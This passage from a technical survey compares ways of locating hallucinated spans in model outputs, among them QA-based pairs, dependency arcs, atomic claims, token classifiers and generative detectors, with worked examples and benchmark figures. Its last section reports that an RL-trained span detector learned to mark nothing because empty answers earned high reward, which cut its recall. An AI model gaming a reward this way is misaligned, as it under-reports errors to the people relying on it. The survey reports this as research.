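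They also tested whether the share of supported pairs reflects how unfaithful a text seems to people. Annotators compared two summaries of the same article and rated which was more faithful and by how much. Across 37 comparisons, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the difference between the two summaries' shares of supported pairs. The correlation was 0.11 for scores based on CLIFF's token marks and 0.20 for the older question-answering metric.

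That comparison favours the new method, because its score used human labels while the older metric ran automatically. When GPT-4o supplied the labels, the correlation fell to 0.54, still well above 0.20. The result did not hold for biographies, where the older metric had the highest correlation, 0.81 against 0.71, although with only 16 comparisons the difference could easily be chance. These tests also cover only whole-text scores, and results for the QA-based metrics had already shown that a metric can score whole texts well and still locate hallucinations poorly.

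### How well models judge the pairs

An automatic version replaces the workers with a model. The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, for three of the nine models that Cattan and colleagues tested. Gemma 2 9B is an open language model, and MiniCheck is a much smaller model trained to check claims against documents.

| Model | Summaries | Biographies | Search answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 82.4 | 79.2 |
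| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| MiniCheck | 70.4 | 78.0 | 76.3 |

GPT-4o was the best of the nine on all three kinds of text. The biographies were easier partly because 15% of their pairs came from simple sentences such as "Roselyn Sanchez is an actress", on which GPT-4o scored 89%.

An accuracy of 76% is less useful for localisation than it sounds. Each summary has about nine pairs. If one is unsupported, and GPT-4o is wrong equally often about supported and unsupported pairs, it would flag the unsupported pair about three times in four. It would also flag about two supported pairs on average, so most of its flags would be wrong.

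The question format itself may help. Cattan and colleagues had a small model, Gemma 2 2B, turn each question-answer pair into a statement, so that "Who ate something? John" became "John ate something". Gemma 2 9B judged the statements less accurately than the pairs, by 6.3 points on summaries, 3.3 on biographies and 3.7 on search answers. The researchers suggest that the question marks out which part is being tested, and that a word like "where" clarifies the answer's role. Accuracy may also have dropped because the small model garbled some of the statements. The researchers tried the conversion with only one combination of models, so the advantage of questions over statements is not well established.

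GPT-4o dates from 2024, and there appear to be no published results for newer models on these pairs. The nearest evidence is from *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on whole claims. It instructed them to split each claim into smaller ones, find evidence for each in the source, and combine the verdicts. With these instructions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 80% to 87% of the time on three datasets, compared with 56% to 66% for MiniCheck. Newer models would therefore probably do better on single relations than the results in the table.

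### Errors inside the answers

Placeholders keep errors out of the questions, but the answers can still contain errors from the output. In the measles table, the annotators accepted "a man who died of measles" as the answer to "Who was examined?", although the article does not support that phrase. They apparently read the answer as only identifying the man. The method's definition requires the source to support the meaning of the whole question-answer pair, so this pair should have failed and the score should have been 6/12.

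Neither reading is satisfactory. Under the lenient reading, a supported answer can contain an error, and the method finds it only if another question-answer pair tests it, as "How did someone die?" does here. Under the strict reading, the method also rejects the correct relation between the man and the examination because of the mistake about the cause of death, which is another case of the inherited error, this time in the answer.

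*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* gives a similar example. In the source, Philips sells over 250,000 units on Amazon and the authorities investigate Philips. In the summary, the authorities investigate Amazon after a record number of sales. The summary's answer to "When was someone investigated?" is "Following Amazon's record number of sales". This answer contains a company, an event and the claim of a record, so a failed check doesn't show which of them is wrong.

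The method commonly marks too much text when the error is in a description of a thing, because it generates questions only for verbs and for nouns that describe events. If the Osei output had mentioned a "50-bed clinic", the whole phrase would be marked wrong as the thing opened, although only the number is wrong. Cattan and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a red car that becomes "John's blue car" in the output. They point to extensions that could separate the car from its colour, such as *QA-Adj* (Pesahov, Klein and Dagan, 2023), which adds questions about adjectives to the scheme.

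*QA-Noun* (Tseytlin, Roit and colleagues, 2025) does the same for nouns. For a team's "30-acre practice camp", its templates produce one question about the camp's size and another about its purpose. A similar question about the clinic would isolate "40-bed". But the model that writes these questions is unreliable. Experts judged only 58.5% of its questions appropriate when it had found the right answer phrase.

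With the questions about verbs included, the system produced 7.2 distinct pairs per sentence, of which only 4.8 followed from the sentence. FActScore's claims, which GPT-4o wrote, numbered 3.2 per sentence, of which 3.1 followed. The question-based units are finer, but a third of them misstate the output, so a checker given them would be testing statements that aren't in the output.

The original system has this weakness too. From a sentence about a man arrested after a body was found at a house in Cambridgeshire, it generated a pair that placed the arrest at the house. It also produced the question "Where did someone militantise?" from the noun "militants". People removed such pairs from the benchmark before labelling, so the accuracy figures above leave out mistakes that an automatic system would make.

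### Relations that a different event satisfies

Placeholders also cut the connection between one relation and the next. In the logical form of the Osei output, a single event e has to satisfy all the relations. Separate checks only require that each relation is true of some event, which is a weaker condition:

∃e ( A(e) ∧ B(e) ) implies ∃e A(e) ∧ ∃e B(e), but the second does not imply the first.

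If the source also mentioned the York clinic's opening in 2015, the pair "When did someone open something? In 2015" would pass, even if someone other than Dr Osei had opened that clinic. The method would then miss the only error in the output.

The prompt that Cattan and colleagues gave their models explicitly allows this reading. Its example is an article in which Real Madrid beats Paris Saint-Germain (PSG) in the Champions League final. The prompt treats "What did someone win? The UEFA Champions League" as supported because someone, Real Madrid, did win it. This helps when an output claims that PSG won the final, because only "Who won something? PSG" fails, which identifies "PSG" as the error. But if the article also said that PSG had won the French league, that pair would pass too, and the false claim would go unnoticed.

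The models received only the article and the pair, so they couldn't determine which event the output described. The human annotators also saw the output, with all the pairs for one predicate together, so they could keep a single event in mind. Cattan and colleagues don't report how often the two readings lead to different verdicts. The danger should be greatest in long sources that describe many similar events, such as match reports or medical records.

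Eliav and colleagues describe a sentence as dividing into facts "all sharing a consistent interpretation", which is the missing condition. They also note that dividing a claim more finely makes each check easier but raises the risk of losing or distorting part of the claim.

*Enoki* instead keeps the names. It splits an output into triples of subject, predicate and object, and adds detail in steps. In its example, the source describes a mushroom cultivated in China, but the output places the cultivation in northern China. The triple with "China" passes and the one with "northern China" fails, so the method marks only "northern".

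A triple linking PSG to the Champions League would correctly fail, even if PSG had won something else, but *Enoki* marks the object of a failed triple, so the mark would fall on "the Champions League" instead of "PSG". Naming the subject stops a different event from satisfying the relation, but it also means a wrong subject can make every triple about it fail.

The results for *Enoki* give some direct support for requiring minimal units. Adding detail in steps raised its span score from 41.9 to 52.1 on one set of answers to factual questions and from 65.3 to 71.2 on another, but the score fell from 41.4 to 37.3 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. The scoring is lenient because a mark counts as correct if it falls anywhere inside a true error.

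Questions that each test one relation also miss links between sentences or clauses. Cattan and colleagues note that their method treats "John missed the train and arrived late" and "John arrived late and missed the train" as equivalent because each relation is the same in both, although the cause and the effect have changed places.

### No results on the span task

Cattan and colleagues cite the experiment by Kamoi and colleagues as a reason for their design, but they did not run their method on that task or report span F1. No one else appears to have done so either. *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (2026) lists the uses researchers have found for QA-SRL, and the only work it names on localising factual errors is by Cattan and colleagues.

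The test would need a rule for turning failed relations into marked words. The obvious rule is to mark the answer of every unsupported pair. On the Osei output, this would mark "in 2015", giving a character-level span F1 of 0.73. On the measles summary, it would mark "an inquest into the death of a man", although the mistake is in the words "has been opened". It would also mark "the illness" as part of what the examination failed to establish, even though another pair confirms that the man had it. Cattan and colleagues regard this as a fault of marking words, which can't show that a phrase is right in one role and wrong in another.

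The 74 CLIFF summaries now have both token marks and relation labels, so they can be used for a test. Converting the human labels into spans would show how much the rule itself loses. Converting a model's verdicts on unfiltered pairs would show whether the method can beat the word search that outperformed QuestEval and QAFactEval.

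## Splitting the output into claims, clauses or dependency arcs

A checker can also split the output into parts and run an entailment check on each one, without generating questions. The parts range from whole sentences down to links between two words. Smaller parts can locate an error more precisely, but they are harder to interpret on their own.

### Sentences

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) shows why it matters how finely the text is split. An entailment model given a whole document and a three-sentence summary put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence. SummaC instead compares every source sentence with every summary sentence and keeps the highest score for each summary sentence. Here those scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which identified the third sentence as unsupported. Their mean, 0.67, is the score for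 the whole summary.

A second version passes all the scores for a summary sentence, instead of only the highest, to a small trained layer. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets, 5 points above earlier methods, but this result is for whole summaries.

SummaC can't locate anything smaller than a sentence, so it could only flag the Osei output as a whole. Comparing single sentences can also cause false alarms. Even if the output gave the correct year, neither source sentence alone would support the whole output, because the year is in one and the number of beds is in the other.

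### Dependency arcs

DAE, which located errors better than the QA-based metrics, checks much smaller parts of the output. A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. Each link, or arc, has a head, a child and a label for their relation. In the Osei output, "opened" is the head of arcs to "Osei", "clinic", "Leeds" and "2015", and "clinic" is the head of an arc to "40-bed".

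*Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) counts a dependency arc as entailed if the source supports the relationship the arc implies between its two words.

1. A parser extracts the arcs from the output and drops those with little meaning, such as arcs to punctuation marks.
2. A language model reads the source and the output together and represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its context.
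3. For each arc, the method joins the representations of the head, the child and the label.
4. A final layer turns these numbers into a probability that the source supports the arc.
5. The mean of the probabilities is the whole-text score.

Goyal and Durrett define a text as unfaithful if even one dependency arc is unsupported, but using the lowest arc probability as the score gave very unstable results. In the 2021 version, however, they reject a summary if any of its arcs fails.

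The model processes the whole output when it judges an arc, so it can identify which opening "opened" refers to. This avoids some of the ambiguity of short statements, but an error elsewhere in the output could influence the judgment. The model needs this context to detect negation, because the arcs don't mark it.

Labelling arcs by hand is difficult, so the 2020 version learned from automatically labelled paraphrases. The researchers treated every arc in a reference paraphrase as supported, and most new arcs in a model's lowest-ranked paraphrases as unsupported. These labels agreed with manual ones 82% of the time. For the 2021 version, they used summaries in which people had marked the spans that contained errors, and labelled an arc as wrong if either of its words was in a marked span.

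To get from arcs back to words, they reversed this rule and marked a word as wrong if any of its arcs was wrong. On the Osei output, the arc from "opened" to "2015" fails, so both words get marked, although "opened" is correct. Correct words can therefore be marked even when every arc is judged correctly. On XSum summaries, DAE had a precision of 69.7% and an F1 of 73.7% for arcs, but only 57.5% and 65.0% for words. The reversed rule probably explains part of the drop.

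Such marks can still be good enough for some uses. The researchers trained a summarisation model to ignore the words that DAE flagged in its training summaries. The average share of human raters who judged its summaries factual rose from 37.4% to 46.5%. When DAE flagged a correct word, the model lost only a little training data, whereas a human reviewer would look for an error in the wrong place.

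### Graph edges

*FactGraph* (Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the grammatical links with links between concepts. It uses Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a graph with concepts as nodes and relations as edges. Sentences with different wording but the same meaning should have similar graphs. In one example, an article reports that Donald Trump has considered firing the special counsel Robert Mueller, but in the summary Trump announces that he will. The article's graph has a "consider" node that the summary's graph lacks.

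FactGraph's model reads the texts and graphs of both the source and the summary. One version, FactGraph-E, judges each edge of the summary's graph. To create its training labels, a program matches the graph's concepts to words in the summary and labels an edge wrong if either of its concepts matches a word that people marked as wrong. The labels therefore spread errors to neighbouring concepts, as DAE's labels spread them to neighbouring words.

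FactGraph-E had a balanced accuracy of 81.1% on XSum summaries, compared with 78.7% for DAE. But this is again a whole-text result, so it is weak evidence of whether either method flagged the right edges. The only direct evidence about location is one example, a summary of an article about a missing woman. Both methods flagged an invented period of "six years", but DAE also wrongly flagged the statement that police had appealed for help in finding her.

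### Atomic claims

Arcs and edges are hard for people to read. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) instead splits the output into atomic claims, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. The method is designed for biographies that language models write from memory, and it checks each claim against Wikipedia.

1. A language model splits each sentence of the output into atomic claims.
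2. A search program retrieves Wikipedia passages related to each claim.
3. A second language model reads the passages and the claim, and answers "True" or "False".
4. The score is the share of claims that the source supports.

As a formula, the score of an output y is

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[C supports a]

A is the set of atomic claims in y, C is the source, and the bracket is 1 if C supports claim a and 0 if it does not. The Osei output splits into "Dr Osei opened a clinic", "The clinic has 40 beds", "The clinic is in Leeds" and "Dr Osei opened a clinic in 2015". C supports three of these four claims, so the output's score is 3/4.

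Checking whole sentences would have been too coarse for these biographies, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

Min and colleagues report that their automatic score has an error rate below 2%, meaning the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole set of biographies, not the share of claims the checker got wrong. ChatGPT checked individual claims better than a smaller model based on LLaMA, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so its estimate of the overall score for biographies written by ChatGPT was off by 6.8 points. The smaller model's best version was off by only 0.4 because its mistakes largely cancelled out. Choosing the checker with the more accurate overall score would therefore have meant choosing the one that was worse at judging individual claims.

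FActScore checks claims but doesn't mark words in the original output. A simple way to mark them would be to select every output word that also appears in a failed claim. The table compares this method with marking a sentence or an arc in the Osei output, assuming every check is correct.

| Part checked | Part that fails | Words marked, out of 10 | F1, counted in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | the whole output | 10 | 0.18 |
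| Atomic claim | Dr Osei opened a clinic in 2015 | 7 | 0.25 |
| Dependency arc | opened – 2015 | 2 | 0.67 |

A better rule for claims would mark only the words that appear in no supported claim. It would mark just "2015", giving an F1 of 1. But this works only if the other claims don't include the wrong year, which depends on how much context they contain.

### MiniCheck and the value of splitting

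All these methods need a model to do the checking. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a small one that takes a document and a claim and returns a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as "supported".

The model has to detect when a document supports most of a claim but not all of it, so the researchers built training examples where this happens. They split a human-written claim into atomic claims and had GPT-4 write, for each one, two sentences that support it only when taken together. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all these sentences, which supports the original claim, and another with one sentence left out, which usually does not. For a second set of examples, they removed sentences from real documents and recorded which claims lost their support. They trained the model on about 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

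The best version of MiniCheck had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, at less than 1/400 of the cost. Eliav and colleagues later found that reasoning models do much better, but MiniCheck remains a cheap way to check many small claims.

In one of the researchers' examples, a one-sentence summary of an interview states that some airlines say they can't control the weather or labour problems, but that experts disagree. The expert in the interview disagreed about labour problems but accepted that airlines can't control the weather. Splitting the summary into its four atomic claims shows that only the claim that experts disagree about the weather is unsupported.

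Splitting did not make the verdicts on whole sentences more accurate, however. When the researchers split each sentence and accepted it only if every claim passed, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 points and the best MiniCheck model's fell by 1.4. The extra checks made the process two to four times as expensive. The researchers advise against splitting unless it clearly improves accuracy, but they acknowledge that their model can't show which part of a claim is wrong. Splitting is one way to find out, so it may be worth the extra expense when the purpose is to locate the error.

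### How much context a claim needs

Atomic claims have the same length problem as questions. If the Osei source also mentioned a ten-bed clinic in York, "The clinic has 40 beds" would be ambiguous. "The clinic that Dr Osei opened in Leeds in 2015 has 40 beds" identifies the clinic but includes the wrong year, so a strict check would reject it even though the number of beds is right.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, call claims with too little context "too atomic". Their example is a claim that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim gives only her name, a document about another Ann Jansson could appear to support it. Adding "the Swedish footballer" solves this. Adding her date of birth and club as well would make the claim harder to verify, because many documents about her leave out these details.

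They set two criteria for a good claim. The first is decontextuality, which means that the claim has the same meaning on its own as it had in the output. The second is minimality. Among the rewrites that meet the first criterion, it selects

argmax |E(m)|

where m is a rewritten claim and E(m) is the set of documents that fully support it. In other words, the best rewrite is the one that the most documents would support. Gunjal and Durrett call a claim that meets both criteria a molecular fact.

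To measure the harm from adding too much context, researchers had GPT-4 rewrite 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers so that each stood alone. One claim was that an album came out in 2018. The rewrite named the album and called it a compilation. The researchers then generated an article that supported the release date but did not mention that the album was a compilation. When checked against this article, the original claim passed and the rewritten one failed, although both gave the correct release date.

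In this way, 13.4% of the claims changed from supported to unsupported with a loosely worded rewriting prompt, and 3.9% with a stricter one. Some of the added details were necessary, such as specifying that a tax deadline applied in the United States. After excluding these cases, the researchers concluded that 9.6% of the claims with the loose prompt and 1.7% with the stricter one contained unnecessary context that could hide the location of an error. At those rates, a biography with 30 claims would have between about 0.5 and 3 such claims. Because the researchers deliberately left the added detail out of the evidence, these figures show how many claims are vulnerable, not how often the problem occurs.

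A second experiment tested the opposite problem with 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. The table shows how often the verdict matched the human label and was based on evidence about the right person.

| Form of the claim | All claims | Unsupported claims only |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic, no added context | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Loose rewriting prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% |
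| Stricter rewriting prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 38.8% |

For the molecular claims, GPT-4 first decided whether the name was ambiguous and which kind of detail, such as a profession, would resolve it. This method caught the most unsupported claims but still missed over 60% of them. The researchers also inspected 25 claims rewritten by each method and judged that 52% of the molecular claims had the right amount of context, compared with 16% for the loose prompt and 24% for the stricter one. The sample is small, but all three methods often failed. The added details also come partly from the output being checked, so they could be wrong.

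Errors can spread between claims even without rewriting. In the FActScore study by Min and colleagues, human annotators marked about 14% of the claims in biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as irrelevant, mostly because the claims depended on an earlier unsupported claim. The score still counted them as failures, so one mistake could lower it several times.

Research since then has not found a reliable way to split a text. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that the benefit of splitting varies with the length of the text and the strength of the checker. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting helps only when each small claim has its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that a bad split can lead to a wrong overall verdict even if the checker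 judges every claim correctly. Splitting too little is also risky, since *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that checkers accepted statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of those parts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a split preserves the truth of the original claim.

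Bad splits may be fairly rare. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, inspected the claims from 120 passages and found problems in 11 of them (9%). In five of these, the split had slightly changed the meaning. Correcting the problems changed the average score by only 0.006, so they may matter little for whole-text scores. But a claim whose meaning has changed can still lead a reader to the wrong words.

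### A test with one known error in each text

In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the part of a statement that a method rates most suspicious contains the error. They took medical statements that the evidence supported, had a language model insert one error into each, and recorded exactly where it was. This produced 300 statements, 75 for each of four kinds of error: a swapped entity, a changed relation, a wrongly attributed mechanism and an invented detail.

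Each method divides a statement into parts and ranks them by how likely they are to be wrong. The method scores a hit if its top-ranked part shares at least one content word with the inserted error. Content words are words of four or more letters, excluding very common ones. Five statements had no content word in the error, so the test used the other 295. Numbers don't count as content words, so the test could not have scored the error in the Osei output, "2015".

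Hit rates alone would favour methods with large parts. If a statement has two sentences and one contains the error, a random choice is right half the time. If it has ten short parts and the error is in one of them, a random choice is right only a tenth of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the hit rate of a random choice:

lift = hit rate − (1 / N) × Σ (mᵢ / kᵢ)

N is the number of statements, kᵢ is the number of parts in statement i, and mᵢ is the number of those parts that overlap with the error. The fraction mᵢ / kᵢ is the chance that a randomly chosen part is a hit.

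| Method | Part | Statements where some part overlaps the error | Hit rate | Random choice | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment check | clause | 99.7% | 62.0% | 41.7% | 20.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | sentence | 100% | 81.4% | 68.7% | 12.6 |
| AdaTriple | knowledge-graph triple | 59.3% | 39.3% | 36.0% | 3.3 |

The entailment check compares each clause with the evidence. SelfCheckGPT-NLI looks for sentences that disagree with other answers sampled from a model. Both did significantly better than chance, as did FAVA, a model trained to mark wrong spans. AdaTriple's lift was not significant: its standard error was 2.8 points, so the true lift could plausibly be between about −2 and 9 points.

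The methods still have different maximum scores after subtracting the random hit rate, so their lifts aren't fully comparable. A perfect ranking would give the sentence method a lift of 31.3 points and the clause method 58.0. The sentence method achieved 40% of its maximum and the clause method 35%, which reverses their order by lift. AdaTriple achieved 14% of its maximum of 23.3, so it comes last on both measures.

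### Why the knowledge-graph pipeline failed

AdaTriple, an earlier and more elaborate system by the same researchers, finds medical terms in a statement, matches them to a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them), forms triples such as "bipolar – causes – diagnostic instability", and checks each triple for entailment. Developers often promote such systems as explainable because each verdict applies to a specific, readable relation.

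Only 59.3% of the statements had a triple that overlapped with the error. In the rest, AdaTriple could not score a hit, however well it ranked its triples. For example, it extracted no triples when the inserted error was "Norway". Some triples were nonsense, such as "strategy – examined by – pill". Coverage was lowest for changed relations, at 44%, and highest for wrongly attributed mechanisms, at 79%.

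Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that both coverage and ranking held AdaTriple back, although they conclude that only coverage did. Dividing AdaTriple's results by its coverage gives a hit rate of about 66% where a hit was possible, compared with 61% for a random choice, so the lift was still only 5.6 points.

A version of AdaTriple detected hallucinations in whole texts about as well as other methods. Its average F1 on five medical datasets was 0.609, the second highest of five methods, and the best scored 0.611. None of these scores is impressive, because flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.67 on a dataset where half the texts contain errors. The results therefore show that a method can match others at detection and still locate errors badly, but they don't show that this would be true of a good detector.

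QA-based metrics fail in similar ways. They can't flag a span if the filter has removed its question, just as AdaTriple can't flag a word that is in none of its triples. Both also convert the output before checking it, and a part can fail the check because the conversion went wrong or brought in an error from elsewhere. Splitting a text into small parts therefore doesn't ensure that the flagged part is the wrong one. The clause method avoids some of these problems because its clauses cover almost the whole text and keep the original wording, but its top-ranked clause still missed the error in 38% of the statements.

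### Errors without a clear location

Chen and colleagues also tried to build a test from 40 hallucinations in an existing medical dataset, without inserting any errors themselves. They had three language models mark the erroneous spans, and the models' annotations largely matched, with an average span F1 of 0.87. But a human expert who reviewed 18 of the marked spans fully accepted only one and partly accepted another.

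Most of these hallucinations reversed the whole conclusion of a study. One stated that the type of tibial component in a joint implant has no significant effect on alignment and that the design of the femoral component is decisive, the opposite of what the source reports. No single word or phrase is the error, so the researchers excluded these examples when scoring the methods. Their results therefore apply only to errors with a clear location. For other errors, a method that has to choose one clause or triple would give a misleading answer.

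## Models trained to mark unfaithful spans

Researchers can also train a model to mark the words that the source does not support, without first splitting the output into questions, claims or arcs. The model reads the source and the output together, then either labels every token of the output or lists the unsupported spans.

### Labels on tokens

The simplest scheme has two labels, "supported" and "unsupported". *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) uses three. B (begin) marks the first token of a wrong span, I (inside) marks any later token of the same span, and O (outside) marks every other token. The table applies these labels to the end of the Osei output, treating each word as one token.

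| Text marked as wrong | clinic | in | Leeds | in | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2015" | O | O | O | O | B |
| "in 2015" | O | O | O | B | I |
| "in Leeds" and "in 2015", as two errors | O | B | I | B | I |

Two labels could not represent the last row, because four consecutive unsupported tokens would look like a single error. Many models also split numbers and long words, so "2015" might become "20" and "15", labeled B and I.

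Direct marking avoids inherited errors because it doesn't use questions. The model can check "Leeds" against the source even if the output gets the year wrong. It can also mark verbs and prepositions, which QA-based metrics never test as answers. A wrong word may still affect the labels around it, since the model processes the whole output, but the method doesn't force a correct span to fail.

Token classifiers are harder to check than QA-based metrics because they have no intermediate step to inspect. When a QA-based metric flags "2015", a reader can see that the answer from the source was "2012". A token classifier returns only a probability for each token, which does not show whether it compared the right dates or processed the source incorrectly. It also learns what counts as an error from marked examples, so its results depend heavily on where the marks came from.

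### Encoder classifiers

An encoder is a language model that reads text but does not generate any. It receives the source, the user's question and the output. A final layer produces probabilities, as in DAE, but here each one is the probability that a single output token is unsupported. A program then joins neighbouring tokens flagged as unsupported into spans.

*LettuceDetect* (2025) presents two such encoders, trained on the human-marked errors in RAGTruth. Both are small, at 149 million and 395 million parameters. According to KR Labs, which publishes the tool, the larger one has an F1 of 79.2% for identifying which RAGTruth outputs contain an error, 15.8 points above GPT-4. Its F1 for locating the erroneous spans is only 59%, as given in *SOPO*. The gap between the two scores is widest on articles written from structured data about businesses, where the F1 is 89% for whole articles and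 60% for spans.

The marks can be much too wide. In KR Labs' own example, France's population is 67 million in the source and 69 million in the answer. The detector marks the entire sentence about the population, with a confidence of 0.99, although only the number is wrong.

Marking spans by hand is expensive, and RAGTruth is only in English. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces PsiloQA, a dataset in 14 languages in which GPT-4o marked the hallucinated spans.

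1. GPT-4o reads a Wikipedia passage and writes questions with reference answers.
2. Other language models, 24 in all, answer the questions without the passage, so they often get facts wrong.
3. GPT-4o compares each answer with the passage and the reference answer, and marks the words that conflict with them.
4. Filters remove subjective questions, incomplete questions and refusals to answer.

This produced 63,792 training examples for about $535. Rykov and colleagues estimate that human annotation of RAGTruth's question-answering part, which has about 5,000 training examples, cost around $3,000. The models made the errors in PsiloQA without being asked to, and about four-fifths of the answers contain at least one.

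To check GPT-4o's marks, three people annotated 100 of the English answers. The overlap between two people's marks (the text that both marked, divided by the text that either marked) averaged 76.8%. GPT-4o's marks had a 71.0% overlap with the text that at least one person had marked. This suggests that GPT-4o's marks match people's nearly as well as people's marks match each other, but the sample is small and covers only one of the 14 languages.

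Encoders trained on PsiloQA did better than the other methods Rykov and colleagues tried. The overlap with GPT-4o's marks was 0.71 in English and 0.62 across all the languages for mmBERT, a multilingual encoder. It was 0.40 and 0.38 for Qwen2.5-32B, a much larger model given only a prompt with a few examples. Part of this advantage probably comes from learning how GPT-4o marks errors, such as how many surrounding words it includes.

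*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends the approach to languages such as Danish and Icelandic. A language model writes deliberately wrong answers with the errors already labelled, and the researchers train encoders on these answers.

### Generators that list the wrong text

A generative model can list the erroneous spans instead of labelling tokens. FAVA, released in 2024, was the forerunner of this approach. According to Rykov and colleagues, its developers used language models to insert several predefined types of error into text, then trained FAVA to find and correct them. FAVA was one of the methods that located errors better than chance in the medical test by Chen and colleagues.

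Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, trained a newer model of this kind from Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters. For each error, the trained model quotes the wrong text and gives a category (contradiction, unsupported addition or fabricated reference) and a finer type. For the Osei output, it should list one error, "2015", with the category "contradiction" and the type "temporal". A program then searches the output for the quoted text to find its position. This can go wrong if the model misquotes the output or quotes something as short as "in", which occurs more than once.

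The researchers built new examples by inserting errors into correct answers about five kinds of source: program code, messages from developer tools, research papers, README files (which describe software projects) and Wikipedia pages. A language model proposed a small replacement, such as "2015" for "2012", and a program made the change and recorded its exact location. The program rejected a change if it covered too much of the answer or if it introduced an invented name that already appeared in the source. About half of the attempted errors in code passed these checks. The process produced 74,285 examples, half of them with errors. New examples make up a little under half of the training data, and the rest comes from RAGTruth and PsiloQA.

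Correct code in an answer often calls functions defined in other files. If the source leaves those files out, a real function looks just like an invented one. Kovács and colleagues therefore added the missing definitions to the source, along with documentation for external libraries.

The table shows span F1 for their model, for an mmBERT encoder trained on the same data, and for gpt-oss-120b, a large open model that received only a prompt.

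| Test data | Origin of the errors | 2B generator | Encoder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| README files | inserted | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia pages | inserted | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Research papers | inserted | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| PsiloQA | natural, marked by GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.71 | not tested |
| Tool messages | inserted | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Code | inserted | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
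| RAGTruth | natural, marked by people | 0.57 | 0.53 | not tested |
| All | mixed | 0.69 | 0.64 | not tested |

The generator scores higher than the encoder on every kind of data, though the encoder takes less compute to run. The comparison favours the generator on long sources, because it could process 32,768 tokens while the encoder was trained with a limit of 8,192. Naming the type of an error is harder than finding the error. The overall score falls from 0.69 to 0.59 if a span counts only when its category is right, and to 0.47 if the finer type must be right too.

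On code, LettuceDetect-large scored 0.17. The best prompted model, Nemotron-3-Ultra with 550 billion parameters, scored 0.22 even with instructions written for code. It found 59% of the wrong text, but only 13% of what it marked was wrong. Kovács and colleagues explain that prompted models often flagged correct new code as unsupported because it was not in the source. A bug fix is never in the old code, so a detector must judge whether the change follows from the user's request. The trained model had thousands of examples of this distinction, whereas LettuceDetect-large had learned from ordinary text.

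Judging whole answers was no easier for most of these systems. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67 on the code answers, so it flagged essentially all of them. LettuceDetect-large and the prompted models had F1 scores between 0.66 and 0.70, hardly better than flagging everything.

### Reinforcement learning with span F1 as the reward

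The models above learn to copy the correct marks. Reinforcement learning instead lets a model try different markings and rewards the better ones. This can train a model to reason in writing before it answers, even without examples of correct reasoning.

Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) were the first to train a span detector in this way, in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*. They began by testing whether reasoning helped untrained models. It made no difference to Qwen2.5-7B with one attempt per example, but when they generated many attempts and kept the best, the attempts with reasoning did much better. Choosing the best attempt requires the human marks, so this method can't be used as a detector, but it showed that the model could sometimes reason its way to the right span. Training could make it do so more often.

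Their system, RL4HS, uses span F1 as the reward. If the output has no errors and the model marks none, the reward is 1. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates a group of attempts at the same example and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Four attempts at the Osei output would have the following values.

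| Marked text | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "2015" | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| "in 2015" | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| the whole sentence | 0.15 | −0.77 |
| nothing | 0.00 | −1.15 |

Marking nothing is the worst attempt here, but it does well across the whole dataset. An empty list gets the full reward on a faithful output, while on an unfaithful one the model has to mark the exact words to get as much, and small mistakes lower the reward substantially. Su and colleagues found that attempts with an empty list had a higher average advantage than attempts that marked something. As training went on, the model marked less and less, and its recall fell while its precision stayed high.

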